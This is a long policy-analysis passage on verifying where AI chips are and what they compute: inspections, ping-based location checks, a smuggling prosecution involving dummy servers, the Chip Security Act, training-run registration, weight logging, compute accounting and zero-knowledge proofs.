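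Having the chips sign the records would link a training run to the chip registry. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that each chip occasionally sign a hash of the part of the model in its memory. Inspectors could then compare the hash with the developer's training transcript. The paper estimates that this would take one to five years to develop.

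In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose putting a second processor beside each accelerator, inside a tamper-proof case. Whenever the accelerator passes on a result, the second processor attaches a signed receipt for the computing that went into it. Inspectors could add up these receipts to find how much computing went into the finished model.

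Adding up receipts must not count the same work twice. Suppose chip 1 performs 3 units of work and sends the result to chips 2 and 3, which perform 2 units each. Chips 2 and 3 each issue a receipt for 5 units, including chip 1's 3. If a fourth chip combines their results, adding the two receipts gives 10 units, although the first three chips did only 7. The receipts therefore have to show where each part of the work came from.

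Petrie and colleagues also propose using receipts to show that a developer had not carried out a large training run. The developer would produce receipts for everything its chips did, including idle time, and show that these accounted for the data centre's full capacity. This check would miss undeclared chips too, because they would issue no receipts and the total would still appear correct.

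## Inspecting a cluster before and after it is switched on

Signed records can't reveal an undeclared server or show that a declared one is still in its building, so someone has to visit to check. The best time is just before a new cluster starts work. The operator has to switch on and test every server then anyway, so an inspector can collect an attestation from every chip with little delay. Once customers are using the cluster, taking servers out of service costs money, and inspectors will usually have to settle for a sample of chips.

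United States law doesn't require an inspection before a cluster starts. BIS officers visit foreign buyers to check on exported goods, but GAO's *Export Controls* (2004), an audit for Congress, found that these visits gave only limited assurance about dual-use goods, which are civilian products with military uses. A visit's value depends on whether the inspector tests something that is hard to fake.

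### A site inspection, step by step

Suppose a cloud company says that it has 1,250 servers in one building, with eight accelerators in each.

1. **Fix the declared inventory.** The company signs a list of every server, its position, the chips inside and their public keys, and gets a receipt from the registry. It must do this before it knows which servers the inspectors will test. Otherwise it could amend the list afterwards and call a missing server a clerical error.
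2. **Choose servers at random.** The inspectors draw from the list after they arrive, and keep the chosen servers in sight until the test is over.
3. **Open the servers and switch them on.** A technician opens each case so that the inspectors can count the accelerators. A server that should contain eight may contain four, or none.
4. **Query the chips' identities.** The inspectors plug their own computer into the server, disconnect it from every other network, and ask each chip for an attestation. With the other connections cut, a genuine chip in another country can't answer on behalf of a fake one.
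5. **Reconcile the results with the registry.** The inspectors match the keys against the list. They also walk through the building looking for servers that aren't on it.
6. **Return without notice.**

Under a treaty, the company and the inspectors might not trust each other to choose at random which servers to test. Each side can instead pick a long secret number, exchange hashes of the numbers, and then reveal the numbers themselves. The sum of the two numbers determines which servers to test. Neither side can steer the result, because each committed to its number before seeing the other's.

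Switching servers on is easy in a data centre but awkward in a warehouse. An eight-chip server can draw about 10 kilowatts at full load, and many of the newest machines come as whole racks that need liquid cooling. Inspectors who find servers still boxed in a warehouse may have to send a few to a site with enough power, or come back after installation.

Electricity use gives a rough check for undeclared chips. At 10 kilowatts each, 1,250 servers need 12.5 megawatts, plus some more for cooling. If the building draws 25 megawatts, the company should explain what else it is running. The check wouldn't expose a few dozen extra servers, because their power use would fall within the margin of error.

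A company with several sites could also move the same servers from one to the next, just ahead of the inspectors. They could expose this by comparing keys between visits or by querying every site within the same few minutes, which is too little time to move servers between distant sites.

Return visits matter because a company can pass an inspection and ship its servers to China the next day. Suppose the chance of a visit on any given day is 1 in 180, which averages about two visits a year. A company that has sold its servers then has an 87% chance of being inspected within a year, and it can't know when it will need an explanation ready. Surprise visits are harder to arrange abroad, where BIS generally needs the host government's cooperation and has very few officers. Avellar considers on-site inspections effective but too expensive for routine use, and would reserve them for high-risk exports.

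### The dummy servers

In March 2026, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced a criminal case involving Supermicro servers that illustrates the difficulties inspectors face. The account here comes from the office's announcement, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. All of it is allegation, and the defendants are presumed innocent.

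Yih-Shyan Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president of the manufacturer, and Ruei-Tsang Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. They allegedly directed executives at a South-East Asian company to order servers as if for that company's own use. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. The servers went to Taiwan and then to the company, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them on to China. Because of false documents, the manufacturer's compliance team believed that the company was the end user.

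The buyer still needed something to show anyone who came to check. According to the prosecutors, the defendants set up thousands of non-working replicas of the servers where the buyer was supposedly storing its purchases. Some were in a rented warehouse for the manufacturer's audit in August 2025. The auditor also reportedly accepted entertainment, though the prosecutors' announcement doesn't mention it.

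The conspirators later used some of the same dummies to prepare for a Commerce Department inspection. Ting-Wei Sun, whom the prosecutors call a broker and "fixer", allegedly worked on them in the warehouse with another broker. Surveillance cameras recorded the two men using a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers, attaching these to the dummies and their boxes, and then packing the dummies in the manufacturer's packaging.

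When the prosecutors' office last updated its announcement, on 31 March 2026, Liaw and Sun were under arrest and Chang was a fugitive. The most serious charge carries a maximum of 20 years in prison. The announcement doesn't say whether the dummies fooled the manufacturer's auditor or the Commerce Department.

If the allegations are true, the scheme depended on two weaknesses in the inspections. The conspirators knew inspectors were coming, which gave them time to move the labels. They also seem to have expected the inspectors to look at the servers without switching them on, since switching them on would have revealed that the replicas didn't work.

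### How many servers to switch on

Inspectors need to test very few servers to find dummies like these. By the formula for laboratory samples, if 40% of the servers are dummies, switching on ten at random gives a 99.4% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.6^10). Reading the sticker on every server might reveal none, because every sticker could be correct. If the real servers had all gone to China, as the prosecutors allege, inspectors would have found a dummy by plugging in any one of those left.

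A more cautious smuggler would sell only a few servers and replace them with dummies. If 5% are dummies, a sample of ten has about a 40% chance of including one, and inspectors would need to test 59 for a 95% chance. At an hour per server, that would take two inspectors most of a week. The smuggler could also make each dummy start up by putting a cheap computer inside, so inspectors should insist on an attestation even when a server starts up.

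### Five ways to check a chip's location

Sending people to every site several times a year would be expensive, so researchers have looked for substitutes. CSET's September 2026 study compared physical inspections with four other kinds of check.

| Method | How it works | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Someone visits the site | Cost, and the difficulty of arriving unannounced |
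| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends selected chips to an inspector | Disruption, and time for the owner to fetch a chip from elsewhere |
| Video inspection | The owner films the equipment, perhaps as an auditor directs | Staged scenes or AI-generated video |
| Inventory management tools | Software lists the chips on a network | The owner usually controls the software |
| Geolocation | Satellite signals, network connections or timed replies indicate where the chip is | Varies with the type |

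CSET asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner that only physical inspections and ping-based location verification, one type of geolocation, met all four criteria. The other methods fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability.

This counts against video inspections, which Avellar includes as a cheaper option than visits despite the risk of staging. By Avellar's lower standard, a check can be worth having if it makes evasion more expensive, even though a determined smuggler could beat it. That seems reasonable for an extra check on suspicious buyers. CSET's standard makes more sense for a method the law accepts on its own, because smugglers would choose the weakest accepted method.

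Satellite positioning signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Another type of geolocation infers a chip's position from the networks it connects to. Ping-based verification relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light.

### Timing a reply

1. A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
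2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the clock, checks the signature and works out the greatest distance the message could have covered.

If the round trip takes time *t* and the signal can't travel faster than *v*, the distance *d* to the chip satisfies:

*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

The division by two accounts for the message going out and back. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose a chip is meant to be in Johor, just across the strait from Singapore, and it answers a landmark in Singapore within 2 milliseconds. The chip must be within 200 kilometres of the landmark, or within 300 if the connection could include a radio link, which carries signals about 50% faster. It could still be in Singapore or a nearby part of Indonesia. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply through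 fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds.

An owner can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows, so a chip can appear farther from the landmark than it is, but not nearer. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 proposal from the think tank IAPS, describes this approach as much harder to fool than satellite positioning, though less precise.

A slow reply proves very little, since it may come from China or from a congested network in Malaysia. To reduce the effect of congestion, the landmark can send many pings and use the fastest reply. The time the chip spends computing its signature also adds to the delay, and each millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the radius.

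CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Light in fibre travels 20 miles and back in about a third of a millisecond, so even this precision requires a nearby landmark and a very quick reply. It is easily enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not to identify which of two neighbouring data centres a chip is in.

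The most serious attack is to steal the chip's private key. If a smuggler put the key in a small device in Johor, the device would answer every ping on time while the chip worked in Shenzhen. Relaying the pings to Shenzhen wouldn't work, because the relay would add the 26 milliseconds of delay that the landmark checks for. Tee and Happel proposed fingerprinting the chip itself to counter key theft.

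### Why pings and visits work better together

A ping system can query the same hundred thousand chips every day, but only if they are switched on and connected to the internet. Someone also has to decide how to interpret a missing response. The buyer in the New York case was supposedly keeping its servers in storage, so a lack of response would have looked normal for a while.

It would make sense to give each buyer a deadline, such as 60 days after delivery, for the server to answer a ping from its declared location. If the deadline passes without an answer, inspectors would go and switch the server on. Avellar likewise suggests using pings to detect anomalies and following up with a video check or a visit. Inspectors could also rule out the possibility that another device is answering with a stolen key, because they would query the server in front of them with its other connections cut.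 They can also see things a ping wouldn't reveal, such as the name on the door.

AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues for using pings mainly as a source of leads, so that BIS's few investigators know where to look. It cites a Bloomberg report that smugglers took more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company over six months. If pings had located those chips in Russia, or had never located them in India, BIS could have had reason to investigate long before the last shipment.

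Nvidia already has software for part of this, a tool called Fleet Intelligence that it introduced in 2025. Customers can use it to prove the identity and location of their chips in BIS audits. By November 2026 it covered more than 100,000 processors. Nvidia announced that foreign specialist cloud companies would have to use the tool, but didn't say when the requirement would start or which chips it would cover.

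According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia says the signed reports work only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. H100s and H200s have attestation keys, but the tool apparently doesn't yet use them for this purpose, so the reports don't cover many of the chips that smugglers have been moving.

CSET proposes that a third party certified by BIS run the landmarks and the servers that receive the reports. Otherwise, the chipmaker would be collecting evidence about its own customers and might prefer not to find violations.

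### What it would cost

IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only ping system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET describes the cost of location verification as feasible but "non-trivial". They may be pricing different things, since writing a firmware update costs much less than running landmarks around the world, keeping a current list of where every chip belongs and investigating alarms.

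CSET compared pings with physical inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, estimating the cost of each method and the number of diverted chips it would detect. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. CSET concludes in its companion article on costs that the best system would probably combine pings with a small number of inspections.

Some invented figures show why pings have such an advantage over visits, and how it depends on the ping system's cost. Suppose there are 1,000 foreign sites, and a visit costs $20,000 and always finds any chips missing from that site. For $1 million, BIS could visit 50 sites, or 5% of the total. A ping system that cost the same would do better than random visits if it caught more than 5% of missing chips. If it cost $10 million, the same money would pay for visits to half the sites, so pings would have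 to catch more than half of the missing chips. That is far from certain if smugglers learn to extract keys, or if many of the chips are too old to take part.

CSET's result therefore implies that pings were cheap enough or effective enough to match inspections across the range of values it tried. Running 10 million scenarios is little evidence that this range was right. They all use one model, and changing the inputs can't correct a mistaken assumption that every run shares. The finding is still plausible for online chips, since every visit costs about the same while an extra ping costs almost nothing.

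The number of diverted chips detected per dollar also does not measure how much smuggling is reduced. Feldgoise expects the extra trouble and expense to deter some smugglers but says nobody can know how many. According to the study, location checks have significant shortcomings, which CSET thinks have received too little attention.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would make location checks, now optional, a legal requirement. It was introduced in May 2025 and cleared the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 26 March 2026, which made it ready for a vote of the full House. Under the committee's text, as Rehman quotes it, a "chip security mechanism" can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including periodic audits or inventories at the approved destination. One mechanism is enough, and the Commerce Department chooses which. *AI Chip Smuggling*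 (2026), from the British think tank BISI, describes the bill more narrowly, as relying on trackers on the chips themselves.

The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, but only as far as practicable and with techniques that are feasible on the day the bill becomes law. Commerce therefore couldn't use this part to demand a new kind of chip, but a separate part lets it require stronger mechanisms after an assessment.

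The committee's version gives Commerce much more time than the original did. The last column of the table shows the latest dates if the bill became law in December 2026.

| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| A security mechanism for exported chips | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| A rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
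| An assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Stronger mechanisms, if Commerce finds them appropriate | Compulsory | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment | December 2030 |

Rehman, who writes as a concerned reader, not a lawyer, objects to these delays and to the word "periodic". Audits at regular intervals give the owner time to move things before the auditors arrive, which is why nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits. The New York case supports the objection, because the August 2025 audit took place at the buyer's own site and could well have counted as a security mechanism under this definition. Commerce would have to add the important details when it writes the rules, such as making audits unannounced and switching the servers on.

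The bill also allows but doesn't require Commerce to record the location and end user of every exported chip the bill covers. Rehman would make this record compulsory. That seems right even if the only goal is export control, because without a central record BIS would depend on each company to notice that its customers' chips had moved.

### Objections and replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that the reaction of Nvidia's representatives in private technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately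 Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays the interview.

Foster's recollection is only one side's account, but Nvidia can't easily argue that location checks are infeasible when it offers them for 100,000 processors and plans to make them compulsory for some customers. A better criticism is that nobody appears to have shown publicly how the system performs against a smuggler with a laboratory and a strong motive to extract keys.

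*The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that the bill would create an "attack surface", meaning more places for hackers to try to break in. It also argues that attaching the bill to the annual defence bill stifles debate. The security concern is partly justified, because any program that answers outside messages can have bugs, and a database of chip locations would attract spies. But the reply to a ping needs to contain only the chip's identity and signature, and Transformer notes that the method needn't expose the data the chip is processing.

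Supporters say the bill would not create a channel for government surveillance. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, companies would hold the location data and would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The group rejects comparisons with the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the government to read messages. It also notes that the bill allows on-site audits instead for data centres with no outside connection.

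The committee's text seems to go further than this reply suggests. It requires Commerce to mandate a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time for repairs. A chip that stopped responding would therefore have to be reported. This is better for enforcement, because a smuggled chip is more likely to stop responding than to transmit its true location. However, the government would also receive reports about some honest owners with faulty equipment.

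CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns that buyers who associate American chips with monitoring may look for other suppliers, and that companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel could present themselves as politically neutral. This risk would develop slowly, since few of those companies sell anything that could replace Nvidia's accelerators in a large cluster. It would grow if the United States later used the same mechanism for purposes buyers had not agreed to.

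### The defence bill

The Chip Security Act's best chance of becoming law is the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control measures to it. Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

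House and Senate leaders later agreed to include the three measures but still needed approval from Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee. Scott gave it on 3 December, the first time he had signalled support, according to Political Wire. Faisal reported the next day that Scott's was the last approval needed and that the text of the defence bill could appear within days. Until the text is published, the one-year deadline, the choice of mechanisms and the optional record of chip locations could still change. Both chambers would then have to pass the bill and the president would have to sign it.

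## Registering a training run and checking what was declared

Inspectors can confirm that every registered chip is in its declared place without knowing what the chips have been computing. They could check this if developers registered large training runs. A developer would describe a run to an authority before starting it, report what happened afterwards, and let inspectors compare both accounts with evidence from the chips. Some laws already require part of this reporting, but they rely on developers' own figures.

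### How soon a run becomes large

Most rules define a large run by its total number of operations. To work out the total, multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they achieve, and the length of the run. Suppose a developer has 20,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, which is roughly the speed of an H100 on 16-bit numbers, and that they achieve 40% of it:

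20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^18 operations a second

At about 6.9 × 10^23 operations a day, the cluster reaches the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about 14.5 days and the usual American threshold of 10^26 in about 145 days. For comparison, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations on 16,384 H100s, according to Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*.

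The developer knows what share of peak speed its chips achieve, but a regulator has to estimate it. If the chips achieved 50% instead of 40%, the same cluster would reach 10^25 operations in under 12 days. With 100,000 chips at 40%, the developer would need only three days, so a regulator that wants time to ask questions about a run has to know about it before it starts.

### What developers have to report

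The EU's AI Act gives a developer two weeks to notify the European Commission after its model meets the 10^25 threshold, or after the developer learns that it will. Without the second condition, the developer in the example could wait until two weeks after crossing the threshold, when its model would have used nearly 2 × 10^25 operations. Developers reserve computing time well in advance, so they should normally know before training begins that a model will meet the threshold. The notification covers the model rather than the training run, and the developer doesn't need permission to continue.

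California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Their developers must publish information about each new model and report critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days, and the largest developers must also publish a safety framework. The law doesn't require developers to register a training run in advance. New York has already opened registration for large developers under its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, but this registration covers companies rather than training runs.

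The United States came closest to advance registration under the 2023 executive order, which has since been revoked. O'Gara and colleagues note that the order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In September 2024, BIS proposed that developers report quarterly on large runs they planned for the next six months, but it never finalised the rule. The rule would also have covered clusters with a theoretical speed above 10^20 operations a second. The 20,000-chip cluster has a fifth of that speed, so its owner would have had to report a five-month run but not the cluster itself.

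*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed registering models rather than training runs. Developers would confidentially tell their government each large model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. The threshold for registration would be slightly above the capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-4. Developers would keep their models and data, but it would be illegal to deploy or use an unregistered model, so customers could ask for proof of registration. This would put pressure on companies that sell products, but much less on a developer that trained a model for its own use, because it would have no customers to ask for proof.

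Hadfield and colleagues would not require approval for a model, but the strictest proposals would require approval for each job. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes one version in which chips would run a job only with a verifier's signature. The paper estimated in 2024 that this would take two to five years to develop.

### What the two filings would contain

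No law prescribes a form for registering a training run, but researchers have suggested what to include. Tan and colleagues would have a developer record the data, code and settings behind a finished model, as well as the hardware and dates. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would add promises made before the run, such as a maximum number of operations. Combining these items with the chip registry would give two filings like the following.

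| | Before the run | After the run |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Registered chips to be used, and planned dates | Chips used, and hours each was active |
| Size | Planned operations and an upper limit | Operations carried out |
| Data | Hash of the dataset and of the planned order | Hash of the data used, and any changes |
| Code and settings | Hashes of the code, settings and random seed | Changes, crashes and restarts |
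| Model | Hash of the starting weights | Hashes of saved versions and of the final model |

Weights are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. The hashes commit the developer to its data and methods without revealing them.

Suppose the developer with 20,000 chips declares a 60-day run and an upper limit of 4.5 × 10^25 operations. Afterwards it reports a model with 450 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). If the model uses all its weights for every token, training takes about six operations per weight per token:

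6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 4.05 × 10^25

Sixty days on this cluster would allow about 4.15 × 10^25 operations, so the filings are consistent with each other and with the limit. But every figure came from the developer, which could have trained a larger model than the one it described, or used the cluster for another month without reporting it.

### Logging the weights on each chip

Shavit designed the best-known scheme for catching such a developer. It relies on the fact that a chip taking part in a training run has some of the model's weights in its memory.

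1. At random moments, the chip's firmware briefly pauses the chip and copies the weights in its memory. In a large run these are only a small part of the model. The firmware logs a hash of them where the owner can't alter it, and the developer keeps the copy. If the developer could predict the moment, it could swap in harmless weights just beforehand.
2. The developer keeps a training transcript. This contains the settings and random seed, the training data in order, and checkpoints, which are complete copies of the model saved at intervals. Inspectors receive only hashes of the transcript.
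3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a directory of owners. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read its log, either at the data centre or at a neutral site.
4. For every logged hash, the developer must produce the transcript of the run that the weights came from.
5. The developer loads the transcript into a trusted cluster, a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster repeats the training between a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and compares the results.
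6. Programs on the trusted cluster check whether the run followed the rules, for example on total operations or on the kind of data used. Inspectors learn the answer without seeing the data.

In the fifth step, the cluster starts from a checkpoint *W*ᵢ, carries out the next *k* updates with the recorded data, and gets its own version *W*′ᵢ₊ₖ of the next checkpoint. It accepts the transcript if the distance between the two versions is small enough:

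‖*W*ᵢ₊ₖ − *W*′ᵢ₊ₖ‖ < ε

The tolerance ε is necessary because chips round numbers slightly differently, so even an honest developer usually can't reproduce its own run exactly.

One chip's share of the weights contains millions or billions of numbers, which is enough to identify a run. Even if each number could take only two values, there would be far more than 2^1,000,000 possible combinations, so two unrelated runs will not produce the same one by chance.

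### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors need to find only one chip that took part in a forbidden run and logged it. Suppose the developer owns *C* chips, each able to do *a* operations a day, and wants to complete a run of *H* operations in *T* days. It needs at least *H*/(*aT*) chips. If each chip logs its weights *f* times a day on average, the chance that it does so at least once during the run is 1 − e^(−*fT*). When inspections cover the same period as the run, the chance that a randomly chosen chip provides evidence is therefore:

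*q* = *H*/(*aTC*) × (1 − e^(−*fT*))

Inspectors must check ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *q*) chips to have a chance *p* of finding evidence, where *q* is the chance of finding it on any one chip. The same reasoning applies to laboratory samples.

A developer with 100,000 H100s would need about 3,800 of them, or 3.8%, running at full speed to finish a forbidden run of about 10^25 operations in 30 days. With one log every ten days, each of those chips has a 95% chance of recording the run, so the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence, *q*, is about 3.6%. Inspectors would need to check 63 chips a month, or 756 a year, for a 90% chance of finding evidence each month. Shavit's calculations, which use a slight approximation, give 771 a year.

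| Size of run to detect | Inspections a year if the developer has 100,000 chips | If it has 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 2.6 × 10^24 (PaLM) | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

Small runs take more inspections to detect because fewer chips take part in them. To detect a run of GPT-3's size, inspectors would have to make 24,300 checks a year on a stock of 100,000 chips, compared with about one a week for a run of 10^26 operations.

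Some of Shavit's assumptions make detection look harder than it would be. One is that the chips run at full speed, which no real run achieves. At 40% of full speed, the developer would need about 9,500 chips for the 10^25 run, and 25 inspections a month would be enough. Spreading the run over a longer period would require fewer chips but give inspectors more chances to check each one. Shavit calculates that it would raise the developer's chance of escaping detection by less than 5%.

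Shavit also assumes, in the inspectors' favour, that the run uses at least 2*H* operations. The guarantee of detection covers only runs that large, because weights logged before the run passes *H* operations don't show that the developer continued past that point. To catch runs of 10^25 operations reliably, inspectors would have to set *H* at half of that and check about twice as many chips.

Shavit also estimated how many inspectors it would take to check the whole world for training runs of about 10^25 operations. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, they would need to make about 232,000 checks a year. If each inspector could make 1,000, that would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021. The number of chips is probably out of date. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that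 Nvidia alone shipped nearly 4 million data-centre processors in 2023, and sales have grown quickly since then. Twice as many chips would require twice as many inspectors, unless governments raised the threshold.

The firmware is a bigger obstacle than the staffing. It has to find the weights in the chip's memory, resist tampering by an owner who can take the chip apart, and distinguish AI training from work such as climate modelling. Shavit had no reliable way to do the last of these and accepted that some chips would have to be exempt. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that the developer allowed inspectors to monitor.

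### False transcripts

A developer that has trained a forbidden model could also try to forge a transcript of a harmless run that seems to lead to the same weights. Methods for exposing false transcripts were first developed to settle who owned a model, and researchers have repeatedly found ways around them. Shavit's problem is harder than settling ownership because the developer has the true transcript to work from and may be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the original run. In 2026, Ansari still rated these methods as needing research and development.

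Repeating a few random segments of a run is not enough to catch a false transcript. If a developer joins pieces of two different runs into one transcript with 1,000 segments, only the segment containing the join is false, and a check of 50 random segments has a 5% chance of including it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend running tests that take little compute on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights. Models also tend to memorise the data they were just trained on, so inspectors can test whether each checkpoint has memorised the data that supposedly came right before it.

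A developer might also submit "training" code that overwrites the weights with values hidden in the data. Repeating the segment would then reproduce the declared result. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues suggest checking that the code has the structure of ordinary training, in which a simple rule turns measured errors into small changes to the weights.

Another trick is to report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. Shavit would require every run to start from random weights that a known formula produces from a short seed. That would expose the trick, but it would also exclude the many honest runs that start from an existing model. A registry could allow these by linking each run to the earlier model and adding the operations used to train both.

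The developer must make its declarations before anyone picks the sample, as with the inventory for a site inspection. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking outsourced training, requires the trainer to commit to its checkpoints before anyone chooses which intervals to repeat. The training task in that scheme is public, so the checkers can work out the order of the data themselves. But a developer of a leading model would insist on secrecy and would need something like Shavit's trusted cluster.

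The trusted cluster may be the hardest part to agree on. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that developers could start keeping full transcripts within a year, but that a data centre trusted by rival governments could take one to six years. For domestic regulation, a government could probably use its own secure facility, although developers would still worry about leaks.

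### Accounting for the chips' time

A perfect transcript proves that the developer carried out the declared run, but it doesn't rule out other, undeclared work. Compute accounting addresses this by comparing the work the developer has declared with the total its chips could have done.

The simplest record is a low-detail registry of chip use, which lists each job, its size, the model involved, and whether the job was training or inference (running a finished model to answer requests). The registry is cheap and reveals few secrets, but a developer can easily falsify it by splitting a large run into many small jobs or describing training as inference.

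Baker and colleagues describe three ways to make the accounts harder to falsify. In the first, inspectors measure how many hours the chips were active, for example with electricity meters, and work out how many hours the declared jobs should have taken:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × share of peak achieved)

The declared run of 4.05 × 10^25 operations would need about 28 million chip-hours, at 3.6 × 10^18 operations per chip-hour and 40% use. If the meters show that 20,000 chips were active for 90 days instead of 60, the total is 43 million. The unexplained 15 million chip-hours would be enough for another 2.2 × 10^25 operations, more than twice the EU threshold.

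The check is difficult because it depends on what share of the chips' peak speed the developer achieves. Suppose the meters show 28 million chip-hours, as expected at 40% of peak speed, but the developer's engineers achieved 50%. The declared run then took only 22.5 million chip-hours, and the developer had 5.6 million left for a secret run of 10^25 operations. Inspectors could assume 50% to be safe, but an honest developer that managed only 40% would then have 5.6 million chip-hours that it couldn't explain. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such a developer to use its chips more efficiently, possibly with compensation.

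The second method estimates the number of operations from the chips' power use. This is difficult because different kinds of calculation use different amounts of energy. Chips also repeat some calculations during training to save memory, so a run with 10^25 useful operations might involve 1.5 × 10^25 in total. A dishonest developer could claim that extra work was this kind of repetition. The third method compares the pattern of power use over time with the pattern inspectors would expect from the declared job. O'Gara and colleagues would have the chips report the amount of computing themselves. This would avoid the need for these estimates, but it would depend on the chips being secure.

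Inspectors can also rule out large training runs without knowing what the chips are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. The slow links could carry text to and from customers but not the much larger amounts of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. The arrangement would hinder permitted work with images or video, and better training methods might make it obsolete.

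In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a device that records a hash of everything that enters or leaves a data centre. The developer keeps the original data, and inspectors can later demand any part of it and check that it matches both the hash and the declared work. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one. The device is meant to stop the developer from getting a secretly trained model out through the cables unnoticed. It would not prevent the secret run itself, and guards would still have to watch for people carrying out disks. Cankaya and colleagues have published only a design, but they expect that a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months.

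Spreading a run over many sites weakens all these checks, because each site then does only a small part of the work.

Baker and colleagues would also gather evidence from people through interviews and whistleblower programmes, which need no new technology. Large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees, any of whom might report a secret run. These methods seem especially useful for domestic rules, since a government can protect a whistleblower from a company more easily than from another government.

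### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show mathematically that they carried out a calculation correctly, without revealing the private data in it. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that it had followed its declaration, so inspectors would not need a trusted cluster.

The main problem is that producing a proof is slow, although checking a finished one is quick. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 billion to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. If the same ratio applied to the 14.5-day run, the proof would take about 40 years on equally fast equipment.

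A full training run would probably be much harder to prove than inference. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, gives three reasons: training runs for a long time, often involves randomness, and builds each step on the one before. Existing proofs also use exact whole-number arithmetic, while AI chips round their results, so the developer has to convert the model into another form. The proof then covers a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed.

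Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that developers can avoid most of the work of proving a training run by proving only part of it. In their design, the developer commits to its data, starting weights and training procedure before the run. During the run, it publishes hashes of intermediate results, while a separate device records hashes of the traffic between servers. An auditor then picks a step at random, and the developer repeats it and proves that a sample of the computed numbers is correct. With 4,605 samples, the chance of missing an error that affects at least 1% of the numbers is about one in 10^20.

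The design can also enforce a limit on operations. Each proof carries a running total *F*, which increases with every step *t*:

*F*(*t*) = *F*(*t* − 1) + operations in step *t*, with *F*(*t*) ≤ the declared limit

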